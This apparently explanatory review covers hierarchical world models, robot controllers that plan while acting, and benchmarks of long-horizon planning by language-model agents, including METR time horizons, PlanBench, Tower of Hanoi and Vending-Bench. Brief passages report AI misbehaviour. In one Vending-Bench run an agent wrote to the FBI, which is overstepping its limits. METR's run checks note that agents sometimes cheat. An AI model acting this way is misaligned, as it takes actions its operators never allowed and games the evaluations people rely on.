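On the first three tasks, each added level, up to three, raised the success rate, and the planner needed less computation for the same result. Push-T was the exception, probably because of its training data. Higher levels learn from longer clips, and the Push-T recordings are short, so the three-level model had 58% as many clips as the flat one, and the four-level model had 14%. The drop from three levels to four on AntMaze could be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from fifty tasks and three training runs.

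Zhang and colleagues also tested a flat planner on AntMaze that used the higher levels only to measure its distance from the goal. With a two-level model, it succeeded 31% of the time, against 39% for the full two-level planner, so much of that model's gain came from measuring progress more abstractly. With a three-level model, the flat planner succeeded at most 22% of the time, against 73% for full hierarchical planning, so the subgoals were essential there.

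Each higher level learned to keep what it could predict over its own timescale, without anyone specifying what to leave out. On AntMaze, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost much of the detail about its legs, which swing back and forth many times while it crosses the maze. On FourRoom, they lost the wandering dot's position. The walker's plan has the same structure, since her choice of route doesn't depend on which foot is in front.

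This sorting appeared only in tasks where some things change much faster than others. In the three environments of this kind, the fastest part of the scene changed 3 to 13 times as quickly as the slowest. In Push-T, Cube and a collection of real robot videos, the ratio was at most 1.6, and the second level kept about the same information as the first. H-JEPA had little advantage over a shared latent space on FourRoom and Push-T, but with three levels it was nearly twice as successful as HWM on AntMaze.

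Independent researchers have partly confirmed the AntMaze results. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, ran the published two-level H-JEPA models and measured 37% success, close to the original 39%. They didn't rerun the three-level version, which produced the headline result.

### Good subgoals are hard to find

Adding a level can also make a planner worse. In July, Caselli and colleagues froze LeWorldModel and put an upper level of the HWM type on top of it. They then measured success on Push-T:

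| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, best constrained search | – | 64.0% | 32.7% |

Replacing the upper planner's subgoals with real states from recordings of the task raised success at 50 steps to 73.3%. The lower planner could therefore reach sensible subgoals, and the problem was the subgoals the upper planner gave it.

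The top-level search was exploiting errors in the upper model. Caselli and colleagues compared the model's predictions with real recordings in which the goal was two large steps away. With the recorded macro-actions, the model's error was 0.081 for the first waypoint and 0.216 for the second. With the macro-actions the planner chose, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The model predicted that the planner's choice would end almost exactly at the goal, but the first waypoint, which the lower level had to reach, was more than four times as far off as with the recorded actions.

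The planner had found macro-actions unlike any in the training data, and the model mistakenly predicted that they would work very well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a subgoal that an agent can't carry out a "model-induced fiction", and warns that planning inside a learned model actively searches for the model's errors.

Caselli and colleagues therefore made the upper planner start from macro-action sequences in the training recordings and try only small variations on them. With this constraint and the right way of carrying out the plan, the hierarchical planner beat the flat one by 11.3 percentage points at 50 steps and 14.7 at 75. They report the best settings from a sweep for each planner, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. They also used a small model, and HWM did considerably better on Push-T with a larger one.

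The best way to carry out the plan depended on distance. At 50 steps, the agent did best when the upper level planned once and the agent followed the waypoints in order. Frequent replanning lowered the success rate from 64.0% to 48.7%. At 75 steps, the fixed plan succeeded only 22.0% of the time, and replanning was better. Keeping a plan open to revision therefore doesn't always help, and an agent may do better to finish what it started if each revision brings a new and possibly worse subgoal.

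Three groups have tried to keep unreachable subgoals out of the search altogether:

- Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, trained an upper model that turns random numbers into states the agent could reach within a set time. The planner searches over these numbers, with a penalty for extreme ones, and a lower model works out the actions. It performed 135% better than a planner with a single-level world model.
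- *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) groups states by how long the lower-level controller takes to reach them in simulated trials. The upper level then searches over groups that reflect what the controller can do.
- Zhao, Payani and Ding (2026), in *GEMS*, combine generated subgoals with states remembered from experience, and use distance to decide which of the two to aim for. Their planner reached 92.8% on Cube and 68.4% on Push-T.

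These percentages come from different test set-ups, so they don't rank the methods.

Xiang and Liu kept HWM's two world models unchanged but replaced the upper search with a small network. Given the current state, the goal and the remaining time, the network suggests what the upper model should predict next. They trained it on recordings, treating the last state of each one as the goal.

| Task | HWM with search | HWM with the trained network |
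|---|---|---|
| Cube | 51% | 70% |
| Push-T | 49% | 49% |
| FourRoom | 72% | 100% |
| AntMaze | 35% | 71% |

The new network made the upper level more than a hundred times faster, but the lower-level search still took most of the planning time. The subgoals also had to follow a realistic route. When Xiang and Liu spaced them evenly along a straight line through the latent space, success never rose above 5%.

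The upper level no longer compares alternatives, so the better results came from less planning in the narrow sense. The upper level is now closer to LeCun's Mode 1, in which a trained network reacts directly to the current state. People may choose many subgoals this way too. A walker who knows the town probably thinks of the footbridge at once, without reviewing every crossing.

### Subgoals that last as long as they need

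H-JEPA's steps have a fixed length at each level. Wang and colleagues, who studied combinatorial planning, wanted a planner that could pursue one subgoal briefly and another for much longer. In one of their tasks, an agent chooses whom to approach in a social network of 500 people so that they might pass a message on. In another, it plans routes over several days through 500 places to collect rewards on a limited travel budget.

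Their agent learns the meaning of a small set of subgoals in training. A tree search like MuZero's simulates sequences of these subgoals. Once the search has picked one, a separate network decides how much of the budget to spend on it, and a lower policy chooses the individual people or places. The world model predicts a subgoal's result directly from its start, so the search can skip the small steps in between, which it would have to simulate with Director's model.

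Training makes distance in the latent space reflect time, which helps the model tell long subgoals from short ones. A single step is allowed to move the state only a little, while a subgoal has to move it by at least a minimum amount that the model learns for that subgoal. Subgoals that took longer in practice also have to receive a higher score. As a simplification, the search discounts future rewards once per subgoal rather than once per step, so a ten-step and a hundred-step subgoal that end in the same state are discounted equally.

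On the route task with the largest budget, the agent scored 31.6. A version without the tree search scored 15.9, and an earlier hierarchical method that set budgets but no subgoals scored 13.0. On the social network, the full agent scored 324, a simple rule of thumb 314, and the version without search 307. Looking ahead seems to matter much more for routes, where an early choice determines which places the agent can reach later.

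### How close these planners come to Byrnes's description

H-JEPA and HWM both search at every level, and H-JEPA has the most complete set of parts. Xiang and Liu's planner searches only at the lower level, Wang and colleagues' agent searches only at the upper level, and Director doesn't search at either. All five are research prototypes, whereas Byrnes's claim was about popular algorithms.

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. One exception is HWM, which completed up to 70% of pick-and-place attempts on a real robot arm, while its flat counterpart completed none. Zhang and colleagues also tested H-JEPA on videos of real robots, but they only compared its planned movements with an expert's. On Cube, where they could also check whether the plans produced actual grasps, plans that followed the expert's path fairly well still often failed.

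The designers also choose the number and spacing of the levels. HWM can learn from segments of varying length, but its lower planner gets a fixed number of steps for each subgoal. An earlier system, THICK, found natural boundaries by detecting sudden changes in the slow part of its latent state. The walker's plan has boundaries like these at the corner and the footbridge, and they don't come at regular intervals.

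Goal images are another limitation of HWM and H-JEPA. A photograph of milk on the kitchen table also specifies the light in the room and the position of every cup. H-JEPA's upper levels can drop some of these details, as they do with the robot's legs, but an image still can't represent a conditional goal such as "milk, or toast if the shop is shut".

FourRoom is the most similar of these tasks to the closed bridge. Each door is open or shut at random when an attempt begins, so the planner can't rely on one memorised route, and the three-level version succeeds 96% of the time. But the doors don't change during an attempt, and Zhang and colleagues haven't tested what happens when a route closes after the agent has set off.

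H-JEPA's lower level sends no signal upward, so such a change would reach the upper levels only through the next image, at most ten steps later. The HWM paper suggests using feedback from the lower planner to improve the upper planner's subgoals.

Zhang and colleagues train all of H-JEPA's levels together, and errors at the top adjust the encoders at the bottom, so one could reasonably call the result one network with a search procedure attached. A new goal changes the route, the subgoals and the next commands within one cycle, but a problem with the next command can't change the route until the next cycle. H-JEPA's levels therefore fall short of forming a single state.

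Keeping the levels separate may have a practical benefit. In another AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of a planner one after the other, on different recordings. The planner succeeded 67% of the time when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful journeys, but 2% of the time when the researchers swapped the recordings. Training both levels together on all the recordings gave a 54% success rate.

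The Sokoban network, which wasn't designed to plan, is closer to having a single state, because it represents its planned pushes and its predictions in the same maps. But its plans consist of single-square moves, whereas H-JEPA can plan a course for the next hundred steps before it works out how to move a leg.

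## Can robots plan while they act?

A simulated maze can be paused while H-JEPA computes its next ten commands, but a real robot carrying a cup has to keep its balance and its grip while it plans. The walker in Byrnes's example thinks about her route while walking, an ability that text tasks hardly test.

### Fifty commands a second

Many robot arms take a new command every 20 milliseconds. Engineers now often control them with a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They usually build one by taking a language model that can also process images and training it further on recordings of robots.

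These models are too slow to produce one command at a time. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) report in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that π0, a three-billion-parameter model from their company, Physical Intelligence, spends 46 milliseconds processing its input on a fast consumer graphics card before it starts to work out a movement. They also report that OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds even after researchers had optimised it for speed. A robot arm would need 16 commands in that time.

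The usual solution is to output a *chunk*, a sequence of commands covering perhaps the next second. Models such as π0 fill the chunk with random numbers and refine them over several rounds, ten by default. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) explains that the large vision-language part runs only once per chunk. A smaller action part runs in every round.

A chunk is a very short plan, and replacing it halfway through can disrupt the robot's movement. Suppose an arm is reaching over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that goes under it. Switching at once would jerk the arm, and averaging the two paths could steer it into the obstacle. Black and his colleagues therefore fix the commands that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. The model fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly, and the old chunk influences later commands less and less. With this method, a robot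 could light a match despite delays of over 300 milliseconds, and it moved 20% faster than when it paused to compute. Robots can therefore already plan while they act, but only about a second ahead.

### How quickly a robot can react

A robot can receive a steady supply of commands and still react slowly. *vla.simd* (2026) distinguishes the rate at which a model supplies commands from the rate at which it uses new observations. A robot might carry out 50 commands a second, all based on one picture taken a third of a second ago.

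Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event. If the event happens just after the model has received an image, it can't affect the robot's movements until the model has processed the next one. For a robot that computes while it moves, and events that happen at random moments,

average reaction time = *L* + *E*/2

where *L* is the time the model takes to produce a chunk and *E* is how long the robot follows one chunk before requesting another. In the worst case, the reaction takes *L* + *E*. If the robot stops to compute, the average is 1.5*L* + *E*/2 and the worst case is 2*L* + *E*. For a model that takes 100 milliseconds and a robot that needs 50 commands a second, the results are:

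| How the robot works | Average reaction | Slowest reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stops to compute, follows 25 commands per chunk | 400 ms | 700 ms |
| Computes while moving, follows 25 commands | 350 ms | 600 ms |
| Computes while moving, follows 5 commands | 150 ms | 200 ms |

Following fewer commands helps much more than computing while moving, but it also means changing plans more often, which tends to make movements jerky.

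Lu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, found another way to save time. The first few commands in a chunk need fewer rounds of refinement than the later ones, because the present situation determines them more closely. Their method sends the first command after one round instead of ten, and refines the later ones while the robot starts to move. This made a robot fast enough to play table tennis. But total reaction time falls by less than a factor of ten, because the vision-language part still has to run first.

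Table tennis requires fast reactions and short-term predictions, but little long-term planning. A robot clearing up a kitchen also needs a way to plan beyond the next second, and engineers have tried several.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

One way for a robot to plan while it acts is to use two networks that run at different speeds. In February 2025, the humanoid-robot company Figure announced *Helix*, which controls a robot's whole upper body this way. A vision-language model with about seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a network with 80 million parameters, which controls the joints 200 times a second. At these rates, the fast network produces 22 to 29 commands for each update from the slow one. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models, gives the two networks'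 rates.

The second version, from January 2026, adds a third level. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes it as a ten-million-parameter network that runs 1,000 times a second to handle balance and contact. Figure trained it in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The middle network now controls the legs as well, and the slow network can set goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it.

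In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order without human help. It closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The robot's ability to coordinate its movements and keep a long task in order is impressive, but we can't tell its success rate from a single successful video. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) noted that Figure's dishwasher demonstrations left out small cutlery and did not show the robot coping with a new kitchen.

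Figure has since tested its robots in 30 rented homes around San Francisco where it had collected no data beforehand, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company adapted one base model to three jobs: tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. By its own figures, pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56%, with the task-specific data and the rest of the set-up unchanged, though the robots still failed in 44% of attempts.

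Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, but it is made of separate networks that do different jobs at different speeds. It therefore fits poorly if "one thought process" means one network. If the phrase means one system, Helix qualifies as long as putting steps in order counts as planning. Changing the slow network's goal changes the robot's movements. But Figure doesn't describe a stage at which Helix predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses between them, so it may not plan in that narrower sense.

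### One model that names its next step

Physical Intelligence built a more unified system, π0.5, in 2025. The model looks at the scene, writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. All the experiments in *π0.5* (2025) took place in locations that were not in the training data, including three real homes. Rivière and Denain report that training data from around 104 homes brought the model's performance close to that of a model trained in the test environments, although the robot often failed on its first try.

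π0.5 fits the one-network reading fairly well, since the same model chooses the subtask and produces the movements in successive steps. Its prediction is less obvious. A subtask says what the robot should do next, but not what the kitchen will look like afterwards.

The company's later model makes that prediction explicit. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a system from April 2026 with three parts:

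1. A high-level policy reads the task, the camera images and the list of earlier subtasks, and writes the next subtask.
2. A world model draws pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. For "open the fridge door", it can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which the words leave out.
3. A five-billion-parameter action model uses the words, the pictures and the latest camera images to produce 50 commands. On most of the company's robots, these cover one second. The robot follows 15 or 25 of them before the model supplies more.

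The first two parts run in the background, and the action model always uses their latest output. The world model generates new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the training data only showed the reverse. The predicted pictures were critical to its success, so the prediction did influence the movements. In another test, a two-armed robot folded shirts even though the company had no laundry data for that type of robot. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time.

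The best evidence about planning comes from a robot that was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. It failed when given only that request, because the task was new and could take up to five minutes, but it could do the task when a person told it each step, such as opening the fryer or picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues then trained the high-level policy on those spoken instructions, without any new recordings of movements. After this training, the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach.

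So the robot already had the movements it needed but lacked the plan. It got the new plan from a person's example, not by comparing predictions. The world model draws the result a chosen subtask should have, which helps the robot carry out that subtask but not decide whether another would be better.

π0.7 is more capable than π0.5 but less unified. The high-level policy has the same architecture as the action model, but is a separately trained copy, and the world model is another network altogether. This satisfies the one-system reading, with planning in the broad sense, but no longer the one-network reading.

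### Orders in plain language

The models in Google DeepMind's robots also exchange plans in words. The 2025 report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* pairs a reasoning model, the *orchestrator*, with a vision-language-action model. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator might check the weather forecast and instruct the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model then breaks this instruction into steps, such as picking up the jacket, and if necessary into small movements, such as moving the gripper to the left. It writes down these intermediate thoughts before it moves the robot.

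The action model can attempt a whole task by itself, so it is a candidate for the one-network reading. On eight long tasks, however, it achieved a progress score of at most 44%, as *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports, while the combined system often scored near 80%. (The score gives credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't a success rate.) DeepMind also compared two orchestrators with the same action model:

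| Cause of failure | General model as orchestrator | Model trained for physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Moved on too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed at its subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The better orchestrator halved the total, mainly because it planned better. The general model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, so the table is better evidence of the value of a good planner than of what general models can do today.

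The successors appeared in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's whole body, and that its orchestrator manages tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new orchestrator can think about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes the pauses between steps.

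The orchestrator has to track how far the current step has progressed so that it can time the next one well. Google's tests divide a task into five stages of progress, and the model picked the right stage for 57.4% of video frames. When it had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that takes 50 commands a second carries out 48 in that time. This timing is accurate enough for deciding when to fetch the next cup, but the faster level has to keep the coffee from overflowing.

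Like π0.7, the combined system satisfies the one-system reading. The orchestrator may compare options in its written reasoning, which would be planning in the narrow sense, but DeepMind's scores don't measure how often it does this.

### Predicting the video and the movement together

*World action models* link prediction more closely to movement. They usually start from a video-generating network that has already learned a good deal about how objects move. One in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) predicts the next few video frames, then works out which movements would produce them. It predicts a short stretch at a time so that it can take new camera images into account.

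Other versions generate the video and the movements together. In symbols, the model learns

*P*(future video, actions | present image, instruction, robot's position)

In *Efficient-WAM* (2026), the predicted video and the robot's actions both start as noise, and the network refines them together, so each can influence the other. For example, if the video begins to show the gripper missing a cup, the network can adjust the movement before the robot carries it out.

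Of these robot designs, this one is closest to the one-state reading. It develops the movement and its expected result together in one connected computation, much as in Byrnes's theory. But it does very little planning. The network produces one future and one set of movements for the next chunk only, without comparing them with alternatives, and its goal comes from the instruction. One system, Cosmos Policy, also predicts how valuable the future will be, which would allow a planner to generate several futures and choose the best.

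Running the video prediction on the robot also takes a lot of computation, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) warns that it can lower the rate at which the robot responds to its surroundings. Prediction at run time may not be necessary. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) summarises experiments with FastWAM in which most of the benefit came from learning to predict video during training, and predicting it at run time added less.

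A robot that doesn't generate video may still represent the future in its latent state. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) tested this with a network that must pass all its visual input through one compact state before choosing a movement. The researchers trained the network so that this state could be used to predict features of later images. They then interfered with the state while the robot was working and confirmed that the robot's control depended on it. This is good evidence that one state can serve both prediction and action, but the experiment didn't involve a plan with several levels.

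### Which jobs robots do reliably

Most of the success rates come from the companies that build the robots. In a February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain compared the available evidence task by task but ran no tests of their own. They found that robots have rarely been shown to cope with new objects and places, and that they typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people.

Laundry and tidying were the household jobs closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. A model that predates π0.7 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. A robot from DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Warehouse robots that pick up and move a wide range of goods were probably over 99% reliable.

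The most reliable robots therefore did the jobs that need the least planning. A napkin robot needs precise movements and quick corrections, but its plan stays the same all day. No robot could do all the main parts of cleaning a kitchen, let alone cook a full meal, where a delay in one step can ruin the next. Rivière and Denain also suspect that a new kitchen may be easier for a robot than a familiar one in an unusual state, for example with the dishwasher nearly full. The unusual state requires the robot to change its plan as well as recognise the objects.

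These findings are ten months old, and all three companies have released new models since. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside developers run its latest models on their own robots, which should make independent tests easier.

### Interrupting a robot

A direct way to test flexible planning is to interrupt a robot in the middle of a task. Some interruptions should require a different movement, others a different subtask or a different plan. If a robot is putting a cup away, an experimenter could move the cup a few centimetres, lock the cupboard, or say that a guest wants to drink from the cup. In each case, the experimenter could measure how long the robot takes to respond and whether it changes only what it needs to.

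Existing results cover parts of this. Table tennis tests the movement level thoroughly, since the ball keeps arriving in a new place. At the subtask level, DeepMind describes a humanoid that was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped out of its right hand and landed near its left. Its next written thought was to pick up the bottle with its left hand. The subtask and the movement changed while the purpose stayed the same, as one would hope, but a single example doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

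Hansen and Xu report that their orchestrator stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes the work once the area is clear. This shows that a high level of control can interrupt the movements below it. But resuming the old task doesn't require a new plan, so this test is easier than one in which a closed bridge forces a change of plan.

π0.7's published settings show how quickly each level could respond. Its training allows for delays of up to 240 milliseconds, and the robot follows each chunk for 300 or 500 milliseconds. By Lu and colleagues' formula, its movements would take 390 to 490 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, and 740 at worst. But if the subtask stays the same, the picture of the desired result can be more than four seconds old, partly because a new one takes time to draw. If someone moves a plate, the robot's cameras will show it in its new place while the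 picture still shows a gripper reaching for where it used to be.

The action model may learn to ignore such an outdated picture, since its training includes pictures of varying age and quality. Still, π0.7 does not fit the one-state reading, because new information about the plate can change the movement without changing the expected result.

### Can a thought run at two speeds?

The conflict over the plate supports the general objection that two models running at different speeds are two processes that exchange messages. Between messages, the fast network may continue with a goal that the slow one has already discarded, and the slow network may not detect a slipping grip until it shows up in a camera image. On this view, a robot's controller and planner no more form one thought process than a driver and a passenger reading the map do.

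But if different speeds disqualified a robot, they might disqualify people too. The brain may also have separate controllers for habits and deliberate plans, and reflexes are faster than either. The walker stops at the fence before she thinks of the footbridge and changes her route.

A better criterion is how much the levels share. Helix's slow network passes down a list of numbers, which can carry details that a sentence would leave out. DeepMind's orchestrator passes down words, which people can check. Either way, the fast network gets only a summary of what the slow one computed. *Fast-in-Slow*, a 2025 paper, argues that when the two models are separate, the fast one can't make full use of the slow one's knowledge. It proposes building the fast system inside the slow one, so they share part of a network but still run at different rates.

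This would satisfy the one-network reading without making the robot wait for a long chain of reasoning before each movement. It still might not satisfy the one-state reading, because a shared network can hold an outdated goal in one part and a new observation in another. Researchers could test this by changing the goal inside the slow part during a movement and measuring whether the expected result and the next command also change, as Bush and colleagues did with the route in the Sokoban network.

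## Can language-model agents carry out long plans?

Language-model agents can usually stop to think, because a computer waits for the next command. They also take on much longer jobs than a robot unloading a dishwasher, which can't pause for long and plans only a few minutes ahead. The best agents finish software projects that would take a skilled person days. If training has taught language models to plan, we should see evidence of planning in this kind of work.

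### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

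1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. METR connects the model to tools through a *scaffold*, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The agent attempts each task six times.
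3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

The curve has the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kd*)), where *d* = log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 0.6, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% on tasks of eight minutes. METR doesn't report 99% figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

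The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how far ahead a model plans or how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and they often write in one go a program that a person would build through trial and error. A task that takes a person 27 hours may therefore need only a short plan from a model that already knows most of the answer.

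METR's rule for what counts as one task makes the results more relevant to planning. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault. Only someone who remembers what they have already tried can make sense of the new fault, so an agent can't complete the repair by following a list it wrote at the start.

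The pattern of failures is also relevant to LeCun's argument that errors compound. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time. So GPT-5 mostly failed because some tasks contained something it couldn't do, rather than through bad luck somewhere in a long series of steps.

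### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year.

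The number of hours is much less certain than its growth. METR's previous set of tasks had become too easy to separate the best models, and METR warned that it couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged that set in January, but only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for short ones.

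The time horizons also depend on details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time itself.

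An hour isn't a constant unit of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easy to achieve, but this doesn't explain the more recent growth, which came at task lengths where difficulty does rise.

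METR warns more broadly that its tasks are cleaner than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success, and the people METR times are new to the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it.

### Planning with disguised names

Software tasks require both planning and a lot of knowledge about software. Researchers in automated planning prefer puzzles that need almost no knowledge. In 2022 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released PlanBench, a set of such puzzles for language models. The main one is Blocksworld, in which a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, lifting one block at a time. The model reads the rules, the starting position and the goal, and writes out a complete plan. A program then checks whether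 every move is legal and the plan reaches the goal.

PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules and changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and one block being on another becomes "craves". A conventional planning program finds it exactly as easy as the original. Language models did not:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
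|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35% | Under 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 63% | Under 5% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 98% | 53% |

The large jump came with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It still solved only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, and it recognised only about a quarter of unsolvable problems as unsolvable. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave GPT-5 tasks from a planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered its score, though by less than it had for earlier models. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, so these results are a lower bound on what current models can do.

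The scores before 2024 are good evidence that language models then relied on familiar words. A system that compares the consequences of actions needs to know what "attack" does in the puzzle, whatever the word usually means. But a high score on Blocksworld doesn't show that a model compares consequences, because a solver can simply put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up. This always gives a plan that counts as correct, and it lifts and places each block at most twice. Disguised or unfamiliar puzzles without such a recipe are a better test.

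### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

There is also a recipe for solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that caused a much more heated argument. The player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested the reasoning models of the time on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. Near the collapse, they also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

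Alex Lawsen replied within days with two main objections. The first was that a long solution might not fit into the model's answer, and some models had written that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models could write it. The second was that the puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had counted every attempt at those versions as a failure.

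The second objection is right. A later replication by researchers in Spain found that models could solve very large versions of the river puzzle when a solution existed. The first objection explains less, because models failed at around eight to ten discs, while a 12-disc solution fits within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens if each move takes about ten tokens. The Spanish group also found that models struggled at about eight discs when they solved the disc puzzle in stages.

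A sudden collapse needn't mean that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning. If it makes each move correctly with a fixed probability, its chance of a perfect solution is:

| Discs | Moves | Each move 99.9% reliable | Each move 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 44% |

The Apple study still supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, repetitive procedure by writing down every step, even when they had the instructions. This weakness in execution is little evidence of whether they could choose between plans, since the Tower of Hanoi leaves no meaningful choices to a player who knows the procedure.

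Later in 2025, researchers at Cognizant's AI Lab got a small language model to solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked for one move at a time, included the method for solving the puzzle in the instructions, and repeated each request until one answer was several votes ahead of any other. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winner has to lead by *m* votes, the chance that the wrong answer wins is about (0.01/0.99)^*m*. A lead of three gives a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without error, and a lead of four gives 99%. So software can make a model carry out a million steps almost perfectly, although in this case people had supplied the entire plan.

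### Shops, games and unfamiliar rules

Nothing unexpected happens in puzzles of this kind, but a shop owner has to deal with customers, suppliers and prices that change while a plan is being carried out. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep the machine full. Each of these jobs is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them for months.

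Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more money on average than the one person who tried, about $2,200 against $840, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, the agent misread its situation, decided that the daily fee was a crime and wrote to the FBI. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's input filling up, so they weren't simply caused by running out of memory. For a later version that lasts a simulated year, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in business for the full year and reached about $8,000, which was the best result until then but still far below that estimate.

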